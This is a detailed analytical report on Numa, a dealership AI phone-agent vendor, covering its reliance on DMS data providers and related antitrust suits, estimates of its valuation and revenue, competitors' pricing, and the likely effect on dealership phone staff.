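A sudden loss of access would be worse than a price rise. Toma's *Vendor Terms*, a standard contract for companies that supply it with dealership data, include notice periods and a backup plan in case business conditions change, evidently because Toma worried about losing a data feed at short notice. Toma also pays no royalties for the data under these terms, but a large DMS company would have little reason to accept that.

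Another way to reduce the dependence is to put the dealership's data in a separate system. *QoreAI launches unified dealership data platform, adds Lokam.ai as application partner* (Overby, 2026) describes one such product, which launched in June with an AI agent company as its first partner. Such a system could spare a dealer from connecting every new agent separately. But the platform still has to get the repair orders out of the DMS, so the dependence shifts to the company that runs the platform.

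### Lawsuits over dealer data

CDK once let outside companies collect dealers' data from its DMS, while Reynolds kept its system closed. Shearman & Sterling's *Seventh Circuit Rejects Preliminary Injunction* covers an early dispute over this access, in which the integrator Authenticom sued both companies. A trial court ordered them to give Authenticom access while the case continued. In November 2017 an appeals court overturned the order, partly because it forced CDK and Reynolds to do business with Authenticom.

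Software vendors did better in a later class action against CDK. They argued that it had made them overpay for dealership data by restricting access to it. CDK agreed in January 2025 to pay $630 million but denied wrongdoing, according to Scarcella (2025), in *Auto Tech Firm CDK Reaches $630 Million Settlement*. CBT News' *CDK Global settles antitrust claims for $630 million amid data access disputes* reports that the class included 243 companies and originally sought $490 million in damages, which a court could have tripled.

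That works out to about $2 million in alleged overcharges per company. The average is a poor guide to what Numa would pay today, because the class covered purchases since October 2013 and large vendors presumably accounted for much of the total. Still, it shows that data access can be a major expense for companies that sell software to dealerships.

Dealers sued too, alleging that CDK and Reynolds conspired to charge unlawful prices for their systems and for data integration. CDK agreed to pay them $100 million, the dealers' lawyers at Milberg Coleman Bryson Phillips Grossman and Bellavia Blatt announced in *Dealership Class Counsel Settles With CDK for $100 Million* (2024). Reynolds had settled earlier for $29.5 million, according to Claim Depot's *Dealership DMS Antitrust Settlement*.

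Tekion's lawsuit against CDK is about dealers who want to change systems. Announcing the suit in December 2024, Tekion's chief executive, Jay Vijayan, accused CDK of "holding dealers’ data hostage" (Tekion, 2024). One of Tekion's examples is Asbury Automotive Group, a large dealer group that wanted to move four stores to Tekion. According to Tekion's account in Auto Remarketing's *Tekion files federal antitrust lawsuit against CDK Global*, CDK sued Asbury after it tried to access its own data, and handed the data over only when a Georgia court ordered it to. If a group of Asbury's size needed a court order, a family with two stores would have little chance of making CDK release its data.

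In July 2025 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to dismiss Tekion's case. Midpage's *Tekion Corp. v. CDK Global* (2025), a summary of the ruling, puts CDK's alleged market share at about 60% of the revenue from franchised dealerships. CDK says this is too high, and the judge decided only that the allegations were strong enough for the case to continue. According to MLex's *CDK must face Tekion's US antitrust lawsuit, judge rules* (2025), she also found that Tekion had plausibly alleged harm to dealers, who allegedly stayed with outdated CDK software because switching was too hard.

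Law360's *CDK Global, LLC v. Tekion Corp. et al* reports that CDK asked the court in April 2026 to throw out the monopoly claims against it, arguing that it isn't big enough to be a monopolist. Tekion replied in May that CDK was withholding the data that would show its market share. CDK has also accused Tekion and a data company of hacking into its system to steal proprietary information, and the data company has responded with antitrust claims of its own.

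Some states have tried to settle the question by law. A 2019 Arizona law bars DMS companies from blocking outside businesses that a dealer has authorized. CDK and Reynolds challenged it, and a federal appeals court declined to suspend it in 2021. Numa would be in a stronger position in Arizona than in a state where access depends only on the contract.

These cases give CDK a good reason not to cut Numa off without warning, since another group of vendors could sue. But they don't give Numa a quick remedy. CDK settled with the vendors more than seven years after Authenticom lost its court order, and a startup whose agents can't see repair orders would lose many of its customers long before a similar case settled.

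### What 90% coverage means

In early 2025, Numa announced that it had tripled its DMS integrations "to cover 90% of the market". On its current page for GM dealers, Numa claims to cover "90% of DMS integrations", and its examples include Xtime, a scheduler rather than a DMS. The earlier wording makes more sense. It probably means that about nine in ten dealerships use a brand of DMS that Numa can connect to, though Numa may have measured the market by revenue instead.

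A store on one of these systems may still be unable to use the agent for bookings, since Numa counted Tekion in the 90% more than a year before announcing that connection. A dealer should therefore ask to see the agent make and change a booking on the store's own DMS and scheduler.

Most of Numa's coverage may also depend on one company, CDK. If CDK has 60% of the market, losing CDK's permission could cut Numa's coverage from 90% to about 30%. This estimate is rough because the 60% is Tekion's allegation, and the 60% and 90% figures may measure the market differently. Even with half that share, CDK would matter more to Numa than any of the startups.

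### What carmaker approval gives

Carmakers can make Numa's software cheaper or easier for dealers to buy, but they can't give Numa access to a dealership's repair orders. Popa describes the dealerships in carmakers' programmes as "open doors, not signed customers". What the approval includes varies by carmaker.

GM offers the most support through its In-Market Retail (iMR) programme, which gives dealers funds to spend with approved vendors. When GM first approved the software, Numa told dealers they could get up to 50% off by using iMR money meant for the service department. Numa now says the funds can also go towards its sales product, and that stores in GM's Dealer Digital Solution programme can sign up through GM's portal.

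A 50% discount would cut the dealer's payment from $1,720 a month to $860. A competitor outside the programme would have to charge half Numa's price to match that. But the discount uses iMR money that the dealer could have spent on something else.

More than 240 GM stores use Numa, but the programme can account for only part of the company's growth. Numa added about 900 dealerships between October 2024 and November 2026. GM stores would make up little more than a quarter of that increase even if they had all joined then, and some probably used Numa earlier.

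GM stores also seem to book relatively few appointments through Numa. They make up 16% of its stores, but Numa reports 138,000 service appointments at them, about 3% of its total of more than 4 million appointments. The GM figure may cover a shorter period or leave out sales appointments. If not, many of these stores may use the software mainly for texts and for passing calls to staff.

FordDirect's approval gives Numa access to more than 3,000 Ford and Lincoln dealers, of which over 170, or less than 6%, were already customers. But the approval isn't exclusive. FordDirect has also admitted Impel, around January 2025, and Podium, with special prices for Ford and Lincoln dealers. Chris Thornton, FordDirect's chief executive, welcomed Numa to a "lineup" of service AI products.

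Impel's announcement describes a two-way connection to FordDirect's customer data. The software uses that data in conversations and sends back what customers reveal about themselves. Podium planned to connect to the same platform. Numa's announcement mentions combining its software with FordDirect's data but doesn't explain how, so a Ford dealer comparing the three should ask whether Numa's agent can use those records too.

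Stellantis offers less. In October 2025 it listed Numa on MarketCenter, a portal of approved vendors that only its dealers can see. Numa says more than 2,600 dealers in the United States and 440 in Canada can see the listing. Stellantis checks vendors for quality, reliability and dealer support, which may reassure a cautious owner, but the announcement doesn't mention helping dealers pay for Numa. BMW had also certified Numa by early 2025.

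### A specialist or the company that runs the DMS?

Numa's best argument is that answering a dealership's phones well takes more than access to its records. The agent has to know when a noise the customer describes needs a longer appointment, find the right advisor, and pass on the conversation so the customer doesn't have to repeat herself. A company that focuses on these problems should notice mistakes that a DMS company, busy with accounting and payroll, would leave for later. Numa also works with several DMSs, which is especially useful to a group whose stores run different systems, and lets a dealer change systems while keeping the same agent and inbox.

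Numa's 1,500 dealerships give this argument some support, since they bought its software despite already having a DMS. Buying SocketTime also gave Numa workshop tools that most of the startups don't seem to have. But its individual features are less distinctive than Numa suggests. Flai and STELLA also connect to dealership software, Podium and Mia also handle several channels in one system, and every company here claims to understand car dealers.

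A DMS company holds the records itself and doesn't need anyone's permission to use them in its own product. It already has a contract with the store, so it can add an agent to the same bill, perhaps at a price a separate company couldn't match. The dealer would also have one fewer outside company to check under the Safeguards Rule. An agent that works across several systems has little advantage for an owner with one or two stores on the same DMS.

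The incumbents' weakness is the quality of their software. Mir Arif of Blue Cloud, which led Numa's latest round, told Grigera Naón that all dealerships still work with "legacy software or literally pen and paper". He is exaggerating, since many stores already use Tekion's newer system. But if he is broadly right, the companies that made the old software may struggle to build good agents for it. Dealers who joined the lawsuits may also hesitate to give CDK or Reynolds another part of their business.

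Tekion is probably the most serious competitor, because it has both the records and a newer system designed to work with AI. CDK has more power to make Numa's product worse or more expensive, though using it openly would invite another antitrust case. The startups are easier to swap for one another, and a dealer unhappy with Numa can try one without changing its DMS.

The most useful evidence would come from dealerships that use Tekion, where Numa and Tekion both now offer an agent that can book repairs. If most of these dealerships keep paying for Numa after Tekion offers them its own agent, the case for a specialist like Numa is strong. If they switch, Numa should expect to lose customers at CDK and Reynolds dealerships too once those companies have a comparable product.

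## What would justify a $500 million valuation?

Blue Cloud and the other investors invested in Numa even though the DMS companies could take its customers. The $500 million figure from Grigera Naón's source is a post-money valuation, so it includes the $45 million they put in. By that figure, Numa was worth $455 million just before the round.

The investors bought about 9% of Numa for $45 million, and the $500 million valuation comes from pricing every other share the same as theirs. That is generous, because venture investors usually receive preferred shares, which let them take their money back before the founders and employees get anything if the company sells for a low price. Numa hasn't published the terms of its shares. Under common terms, if Numa later sold for $200 million, the new investors could take back their $45 million, although 9% of $200 million is only $18 million. The founders'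 shares have no such protection, so they are probably worth less than the $500 million valuation implies.

### How much revenue the price needs

The valuation comes to about $333,000 for each of Numa's 1,500 dealerships. Investors often compare a software company's valuation with its annual recurring revenue (ARR). Numa hasn't disclosed its ARR, but we can work backwards from the price:

| Valuation as a multiple of ARR | ARR needed | Per store, per month |
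|---|---|---|
| 10 times | $50 million | $2,778 |
| 20 times | $25 million | $1,389 |
| 40 times | $12.5 million | $694 |

Numa doesn't publish its prices either. *How Much Does an AI Receptionist Cost for a Dealership*, a guide by Wanless on Numa's website, gives no price for the software. It compares the software with phone staff who cost $45,000–65,000 a year each, and with the revenue a store loses by missing calls. It puts that loss at $6.5 million a year for a store that misses 400 calls a week, which is two thirds of the average dealership's service and parts sales. Wanless reaches this figure only by counting every caller who doesn't call back as a lost $450 repair order.

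Some competitors are more open about pricing. DealerAI and Dealer Funnel publish their prices, and Toma's *Automotive AI vendors*, a directory of ten companies, lists starting prices for two more, ShortLoop and BLiNK AI.

| Product | Price per store, per month |
|---|---|
| DealerAI, web chat and 400 minutes of calls | C$1,098 |
| DealerAI, largest plan and 1,000 minutes of calls | C$3,698 |
| ShortLoop | from $890 |
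| Dealer Funnel | $1,249–2,895 |
| BLiNK AI | from $2,199 |
| Numa, one customer in 2024 | about $1,720 |

If a Canadian dollar is worth 70 US cents, DealerAI's two combinations cost about US$770 and US$2,590. So $694 a month would be below every price in the table, $1,389 would be ordinary, and $2,778 would be near the top. The table shows mostly list prices, and a large dealer group would expect to pay less.

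If all 1,500 stores paid $1,720 a month, Numa's ARR would be $31 million and the valuation about 16 times that. But the $1,720 figure comes from ForAnyAuto Group, which had installed Numa in its Nissan and Mazda service departments. If the bill covered both, each paid $860 a month. At that price, Numa's ARR would be $15.5 million and the valuation about 32 times that.

### Did revenue triple once or twice?

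Numa has said on three occasions in 2026 that its revenue or ARR had tripled. In April, Digital Dealer published Numa's claim that revenue had grown 200%, or tripled, over the past year. In August, the FordDirect announcement on WardsAuto (2026) said Numa had tripled its ARR over the last year. In November, according to Popa, Numa said it had tripled ARR "this year".

The claims that revenue and ARR tripled most likely cover overlapping periods, which means Numa has announced much of the same growth more than once. They could describe two separate triplings, since revenue covers a past period and ARR depends on current subscriptions, but Numa would then be nine times as large as it was in early 2025. If ARR is now $31 million, it would have been about $3.4 million in early 2025 across 700 stores, or roughly $410 a month each, less than half of even the lower reading of ForAnyAuto's bill.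 The August announcement also said Numa had "recently" passed 1,300 dealerships, a milestone it had announced in April.

How much more each store must be paying depends on when the tripling happened:

| If ARR tripled between | Number of stores | Rise in revenue per store |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 and April 2026 | 700 to 1,300 | 1.6 times |
| October 2025 and November 2026 | 1,000 to 1,500 | 2 times |
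| April and November 2026 | 1,300 to 1,500 | 2.6 times |

A doubling is believable. A store that used Numa only for texts in early 2025 could since have added agents that book appointments, route calls, look for unhappy customers and follow up on declined repairs. Marchex's *Select the package that matches your call volume* lists $499 to $1,799 a month just for tracking a dealership's sales calls, so one extra product can add several hundred dollars to a monthly bill. A vendor that replaces several products can also charge for more than one of them. Simonds's *AI Voice Agents for Car Dealerships* describes a 30-store group that replaced its phone service, scheduler, voicemail and two other tools with a single platform.

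If Numa counts subscriptions from Ficus and SocketTime in its ARR and many of those customers already used Numa, revenue per store would rise without Numa selling anything new. Investors should value that growth less, because Numa paid for it. Numa may also have raised its prices.

Numa has grown this fast before. It reported revenue growth of 2,248% over three years when it ranked 168th on the 2024 Inc. 5000, a list of fast-growing private American companies. That means revenue almost tripled each year on average, though from a very small base. The August 2026 announcement gives a rank of 443rd, so the three-year growth rate has probably fallen, although rank also depends on how other companies did.

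The growth claim also gives a rough check on ARR. If the average store paid $860 a month in October 2025 and ARR has tripled since, Numa's ARR is now about $31 million. If the average store paid $1,720, ARR is now $62 million and the investors paid only eight times that, which seems too low for a company growing this fast. If ARR is only $12.5 million now, after tripling, the average store paid about $350 a month a year ago. I put more weight on a figure around $30 million than on either extreme, but it rests on one customer's bill and one undefined growth claim.

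### What Numa charges for, and what the calls cost

When Numa launched its first add-on agents in January 2025, it set a fixed monthly fee per user for the agent that scores calls and a fee per appointment for the booking agent. The appointment fees complicate the ARR figure because they aren't subscriptions. A company can multiply a good month's fees by twelve and call the result recurring, but the revenue falls as soon as fewer customers book.

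These fees could still be substantial. Numa counted 2.2 million appointments in January 2025 and more than 4 million in November 2026. If both figures count the same thing, the increase averages about 75 appointments per store per month. At a hypothetical $10 each, the average store would pay up to $750 a month, since Numa charges only for appointments its AI books in full.

Numa says GM's fund pays up to half of some dealers' bills. This helps Numa keep its price up, but those dealers' costs could double if GM changed the programme.

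Investors pay high multiples for software partly because serving one more customer usually costs very little. But every minute a voice agent spends on a call adds costs for speech and language models and a phone line. Numa doesn't disclose these costs, but retail prices give a rough upper limit. ReceptionCrew's *Simple pricing*, for a general AI phone service, lists extra minutes at 14 cents each, which presumably includes some profit.

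In 2024 Numa's AI handled about 16,500 calls a year at the average store. At two minutes each, which is a guess, and at most 14 cents a minute, those calls would cost Numa no more than $385 a month. A store paying $1,389 a month would leave Numa with a gross margin of at least 72% before other running costs. But Numa's newer totals imply something like 65,000 calls per store per year. If the AI spoke for two minutes on all of them, they would cost up to $1,517 a month, more than the store pays. Numa is unlikely to be losing money on them, because it records some of those calls without the AI speaking and its real cost per minute is probably well below 14 cents. Still, a store on a flat fee becomes less profitable for Numa the more it uses the agent.

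Numa also has about 160 employees, including those at its AI development office in Montreal. At an assumed $200,000 each, they would cost $32 million a year, about as much as the ARR estimated above. The company said it was close to breaking even on cash in 2024. It may well be spending more than it earns again, which would be normal for a startup that has just raised money to hire engineers.

### Other AI companies with narrow markets

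Investors were putting a lot of money into startups when Numa raised its round. AlleyWatch's *The Weekly Notable Startup Funding Report* (2026) covers 27 American rounds from the week before, totaling $4 billion. The average was about $148 million, more than three times Numa's round, though a few very large deals can raise the average.

Many of 2026's rounds went to companies that serve a single trade or task. Numeral, which automates sales tax, raised $100 million in its own Series C, according to *Numeral raises $100m for AI sales tax compliance* (Dina, 2026). *Garage Raises $41M for its AI-Powered Marketplace for Fire Trucks* (AlleyWatch, 2026) describes a company in an even more unusual niche that raised almost as much as Numa. Santé, which also calls its product an AI operating system, raised $15 million in October with nearly 1,000 wine and spirits shops as customers.

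Lumin Digital, which sells software to banks and credit unions, is one of the few with a published valuation. *Lumin Digital raises USD $115 million in new capital* (Bacudo, 2026) gives it as $1.6 billion, over three times Numa's. Fifteen of Lumin's clients supplied more than $70 million of the new capital. Customers who invest in their supplier are unlikely to leave it soon, and Numa has announced no similar investment from dealers.

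The closest comparison is VINCUE, whose software helps dealerships manage their vehicles. One day after Numa's announcement, VINCUE announced $93 million of growth capital led by Wavecrest Growth Partners (VINCUE, 2026), some of which it will spend on AI products (Chaturvedi, 2026). So Blue Cloud isn't alone in thinking that dealerships will buy more software. But VINCUE will now compete with Numa for the same budgets, with about twice as much new money.

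Numa's round looks unremarkable in size next to these, but $500 million could still have been too high a price, since investors can overpay for a whole group of companies at once.

### A "massive niche"

Mir Arif, Blue Cloud's managing partner, told Grigera Naón that the auto dealership is "a massive niche". There are few dealerships, but each is a large business. The United States has 16,990 franchised stores. Stellantis has about 17% as many dealers in Canada as in the United States. If the ratio is similar for other carmakers, Canada adds roughly 2,900 stores, for a total of about 20,000. Numa has 7.5% of them.

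At $1,389 a month from every one of them, Numa would earn $333 million a year. The price could go much higher, since the average American store sells $76.6 million of cars, parts and repairs a year, and $1,389 a month is about 0.02% of that. QoreAI's *Per-Rooftop Pricing for Dealership Software* estimates that a store with a full set of modern software spends $8,000–20,000 a month on it. QoreAI sells to dealerships and has an interest in making their current bills look high, but on its figures the whole market is worth $1.9–4.8 billion a year. Numa could take a larger share of that by replacing other products, as it is trying to do with SocketTime's workshop tools.

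A small number of buyers can also be an advantage. Dealers meet in 20 Groups and read the same trade press, and carmakers' programmes reach thousands of them at once. A general AI company may not bother to connect to half a dozen old dealer management systems for only 20,000 customers, which would leave the work to specialists.

Demand for agents is growing elsewhere too. Grigera Naón cites a KPMG survey of roughly 2,100 senior leaders in 20 countries. The share who said their employees widely used AI agents rose from 25% in the first quarter of 2026 to 34% in the third. Those leaders come from many industries, so the results may have little bearing on a store with 65 employees. A 2023 survey by CDK, which is closer to Numa's market, found that 63% of dealerships already used AI for service-related tasks, according to AIM Research's *Numa’s $32M AI Bet is Set to Transform Car Dealerships*.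 That suggests dealers are willing to buy, but it is hard to reconcile with Arif's description of an industry still using old software and paper.

Many of the 20,000 stores also have a similar product already. Toma's directory lists more than 2,000 stores for myKaarma and more than 800 for Pam. With Podium's 1,800, Mia's 350 and Numa's 1,500, the total is about 6,450, nearly a third of the market. The real share is lower, because some stores appear in more than one count, and Podium's count may include independent used-car lots. Even so, Numa will increasingly have to win customers from competitors.

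Those customers can leave Numa just as easily. Numa says most dealerships go live in two to three weeks, and a competitor can presumably install its agent about as fast. DealerAI asks for 30 days' notice to cancel, and Dealer Funnel sells month to month. Toma's *ShortLoop* advertises a 30-day trial with no set-up fee for Toma's dealers. Simonds advises dealers to try three vendors and negotiate on performance. The shared inbox is probably better than the voice agent at keeping customers, because staff use it all day and would have to learn a new one if the dealership switched.

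With so many similar products, prices should fall, but there is little evidence of that so far. An older, undated price list from DealerAI has its follow-up product, Reach, at $799 a month. The current price is C$1,899. The old list doesn't state a currency and the product has probably changed, but the price clearly hasn't collapsed. A DMS company that includes an agent in a dealer's existing contract is a bigger threat to prices.

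For the new investors to triple their money, Numa has to be worth at least $1.5 billion, and more if it issues new shares. By then its growth will have slowed, and buyers may pay about six times ARR, so Numa would need $250 million in ARR. At $1,389 a month per dealership, it would need three quarters of the franchised dealerships in the United States and Canada as customers. At twice that price it would need 7,500, five times as many as it has now. The investment therefore depends on Numa selling each dealership much more than a phone agent.

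## What happens to the staff who answered the phones?

If Numa sells each dealership much more software, dealerships will probably pay for some of it by spending less on wages. One customer paid Numa about $1,720 a month in 2024, or $20,640 a year. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational profile *Customer Service Representatives* lists median pay in retail as $17.96 an hour, or about $37,400 a year for full-time work, before benefits. A dealership that leaves one such job unfilled saves more than the software costs, even if the AI agent books no extra repairs.

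### Four jobs and what they pay

Receptionists and BDC agents are the most exposed, because Numa sells an AI agent for most of their phone work. Service advisors would lose the calls about whether a car is ready, but Ruff's guide leaves complicated questions and repair approvals to them. Roumeliotis wants to automate the claims that warranty clerks prepare.

| Job | Work the software can take | Work that remains | Median pay, May 2025 |
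|---|---|---|---|
| Receptionist | Directing calls, giving opening hours | Greeting visitors | $38,010 |
| BDC agent | Bookings, reminders, missed calls | Difficult calls, replies that need a person | $44,770 (customer service representatives) |
| Service advisor | Repair-status calls, first drafts of texts | Agreeing repairs, calming upset customers | no separate figure |
| Warranty clerk | Drafting claims | Checking claims against the technician's notes | $45,010–49,990 (office and financial clerks) |

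These figures cover all industries. The receptionists' pay comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Receptionists*, and the other figures are for the occupations closest to the dealership jobs.

These wages are low for a dealership. NADA puts average earnings at franchised dealerships at $1,619 a week in 2025, or about $84,000 a year. High earners pull up that average, but even the median in 2024 was $1,463 a week, twice what a typical receptionist makes.

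NADA doesn't count receptionists, BDC agents or advisors separately. Advisors presumably belong to "other service and parts employees", about 15 of the 65 people at an average store, and receptionists to "others", about 13. Both groups must include many people who seldom answer customers' calls, such as bookkeepers, so the number of jobs per store exposed to AI phone agents is well below the combined 28.

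### Did Team Gillman cut its phone staff?

Ruff tells dealers, without giving data, that most groups using this kind of software keep their BDC headcount flat or "reduce it slightly through attrition", meaning they don't replace some of the people who leave. By contrast, the title of Numa's *Team Gillman uses AI agents to increase revenue, reduce headcount* advertises a reduction.

The two accounts are more similar than they seem, because the Gillman case study doesn't describe any layoffs. Some employees left Gillman's BDC as it grew, and the group hasn't needed to replace them. Numa doesn't say how many left, over what period, or how large the team was. The account relies on what Cardenas, the marketing director, says. Cardenas also manages the BDC and reception staff, and calls Numa "a big reason" for the unfilled jobs.

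Total headcount may not have fallen, since the BDC was growing. The case study's later heading, "Fewer hires", is more accurate than its title. Gillman also had two more stores under construction, and a better test would be whether it could staff their phones without hiring.

Another customer hired a BDC employee to answer messages in Numa's sales inbox, according to a testimonial from Arisha Walker, a sales consultant there, that Numa published with an earlier version of the case study. Walker says the new employee sells an average of 15 cars a month, compared with about nine for the average new-car salesperson in NADA's figures. If Walker is right, the software found more leads than the existing staff could handle.

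Norm Reeves, a dealer group with a remote business development center team of 24, had up to 30% fewer incoming calls at some stores, according to Numa's *Norm Reeves streamlines customer operations and accelerates growth*. A 30% drop at every store would free about seven people if the team only answered calls. The actual number must be smaller, because 30% is the best result and the team has other work.

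Willis Auto Campus is Numa's main example of staff moving to better work. Its chief operating officer says employees now spend more time on outreach and follow-up, and Carlstedt, who runs service, says AI is "not going to replace our jobs". He recalls BDC agents losing sleep on Sunday nights because a hundred voicemails would be waiting on Monday. Numa's *Mike Rezi Nissan Atlanta's BDC Was Running on a Desk Phone Workaround* attributes 31,389 outbound messages in 13 weeks, a 37% increase, to freed-up staff time. But software can send messages too, so that number doesn't show how the staff spent their time.

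Neither Gillman nor Willis reports how many phone staff it had before and after installing Numa, so there is no measured evidence from either group on whether the software reduced phone jobs.

The clearest case of Numa replacing people is ForAnyAuto Group, which dropped an outsourced call centre that cost $8,600 a month. That sum would pay for fewer than three full-time workers at $17.68 an hour, the US median for customer service representatives in business support services, even if the call centre had no overheads or profit. The call centre's workers weren't on the dealership's payroll, so a count of dealership employees would not include them. Outsourced phone work was already insecure without AI. Numa reports that Michael's Subaru of Bellevue cancelled a $4,000-a-month outsourced BDC after three months because of its mistakes, and later chose Numa.

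### How a BDC can shrink without layoffs

Dealership employees leave often. BDO, an accounting and advisory firm, cites a 2021 NADA study that found annual turnover of 46% overall, 67% for sales consultants and 45% for service writers (also called service advisors). NADA has newer figures by job title, based on more than 253,000 payroll records from 2025, but sells them only to members, for $795.

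Turnover may have fallen since 2021. In a 2025 survey of more than 400 dealership employees by CDK, the DMS company, 82% were satisfied with their jobs, up from 74% a year earlier, and fewer intended to leave (CBT News, *CDK Dealership Workplace Study reveals rising job satisfaction among dealership employees*).

If a BDC of ten people had the advisors' 45% turnover and replaced nobody, it would have five or six people left after a year and three after two. In practice it would probably shrink more slowly, because new employees tend to leave sooner than long-serving ones. Still, a dealership could halve its BDC within a couple of years without dismissing anyone. Attrition can eliminate as many jobs as layoffs, though the difference matters a lot to current employees.

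Ruff's estimate of the time saved suggests a smaller effect. He writes that most groups spend the equivalent of two to four advisor hours a day on work the software can handle. If he means per store, that is a quarter to half of one full-time job, spread over several people, so an owner with one store can't easily cut a position. A group with ten stores and a central BDC would save 20–40 hours a day, or up to five jobs, so large groups are the most likely to stop hiring.

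### Customer-service jobs in the whole economy

National figures somewhat support the expectation of fewer jobs. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) covers 18 occupations that the Bureau of Labor Statistics flagged as exposed to AI, which together have about 10 million jobs. Employment in these occupations fell 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose 0.8%.

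Customer service representatives did much worse than the group as a whole, losing 130,180 jobs, or 4.8%, according to the Daily Herald. Since the whole group lost only about 20,000, the other 17 occupations must have gained roughly 110,000 between them, helped by fast growth among medical secretaries. An occupation exposed to AI doesn't necessarily lose jobs, but customer service representatives, whose work is close to a BDC agent's, were losing them fast.

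These numbers come from a survey of employers, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI. Companies have also moved customers to websites and apps, which is one reason the Bureau expects further decline. The losses were in their second year, so they began before Numa launched its booking agent in January 2025. But the figures stop in May 2025 and don't reflect the large improvement in voice agents since then.

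Goldman Sachs economists found that job openings had fallen below their pre-pandemic level in occupations where AI can substitute for workers, the Daily Herald reports. Openings fell more gradually where AI mostly assists workers or has little to do with the job. This would be expected if employers were letting vacancies lapse, though it doesn't rule out better work for the staff who remain.

The Bureau forecasts that from 2025 to 2035, receptionist jobs will fall by 2% and customer service representative jobs by 5%, or 141,800. Almost that many customer service representative jobs were lost in the year to May 2025 alone, so losses would have to slow to about a ninth of that pace for the forecast to hold. That looks optimistic, given how quickly voice agents have improved. The Bureau also expects 289,500 openings a year for customer service representatives, all to replace people who change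 occupation or stop working. Employers can leave these vacancies unfilled once software answers the calls.

In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics published a new rating of each occupation's exposure to AI, which it explains in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*. The rating combines three studies of what AI could do in each job with two studies of how people use Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The Bureau ranks the occupations within each study, takes the median rank for each of the two kinds of study, and sorts the occupations into four levels from low to very high. It warns that a high level isn't a forecast of job losses. The rating doesn't separate work that AI does alone from work it helps with, and the three studies of what AI could do assume AI no better than that of mid-2023.

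The Copilot study can't show how many customer service jobs a company could do without, because it also counts activities in which the AI only assisted. In slides for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Broady still cites it as showing that these jobs are "highly susceptible to automation".

### Employment at dealerships

Car dealers as a whole haven't shed staff. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Automobile Dealers* (2026), which includes used-car dealers, shows 1,292,100 employees in October 2025 and 1,296,200 in February 2026. The bureau's *Motor Vehicle and Parts Dealers*, which also covers businesses such as tyre shops, shows employment steady at about 2.05 million from June to September 2026.

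But any effect Numa has had so far would be too small to see in these totals. If each of its 1,500 dealerships had left one phone job unfilled, that would be about 0.1% of car dealers' employees. The total changed by three times as much between December and January. If all 16,990 franchised dealerships did the same, the loss would be 1.3% and much easier to see.

Dealerships have lost phone jobs before. US car dealers employed 11,780 switchboard operators around 2009, according to the New Mexico Department of Workforce Solutions' *Automobile Dealers*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* shows that dealers were no longer among the five industries with the most operators, and that the fifth had only 1,790. Unless the Bureau withheld the figure for dealers, at least about 85% of these jobs had gone before Numa sold an agent that could book a repair by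 voice. Receptionists and BDC agents probably took over some of the operators' work, so the number of people answering phones may have fallen much less.

NADA could find out what is happening to these staff now. Its payroll records cover more than 60 job titles, and many of the dealerships presumably take part every year. If NADA also asked each dealership when it installed an AI phone agent, it could compare the hiring of receptionists and BDC agents at those dealerships with hiring at dealerships that hadn't installed one yet.

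### Who gets the work that needs judgment?

Current employees may well move to better work while the dealership hires fewer new ones, but it is less certain how long that work will last. Numa's Opportunities product also automates the outreach and follow-up that Willis describes, so a BDC agent who moves from answering calls to making them could see the new work automated too.

Extra repairs would create some work. The 4–8 additional visits a week that the software was earlier estimated to bring in are 1–3% of an average store's repair orders. If staffing rose in proportion, the store would need less than one more employee in addition to its 32 or so service and parts staff. That would add about as much work as Ruff's two to four hours a day would remove, but the new hours would go mostly to technicians and advisors, and a receptionist would need a lot of training to take over a job like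 a brake repair.

People looking for their first job have more to lose. Receptionists and customer service representatives typically need only a high school diploma and up to a month of training, and routine calls are good practice for a beginner. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that AI suggestions help beginners most, which is a reason to hire them, but an agent that handles the whole call leaves them nothing to practise on. Case studies also leave out the people a dealership would otherwise have hired.

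The remaining calls may also be harder, because Numa's agent hands over callers who sound frustrated, and those callers will make up a larger share of the calls that staff answer. Willis's BDC agents still seem happier, probably because handling a hundred voicemails on a Monday was worse than dealing with a few angry customers.

A dealer who wants to keep these employees could train them as service advisors. At the turnover NADA found in 2021, a store with six advisors would have two or three vacancies a year. BDC agents already know the scheduler and many of the customers.
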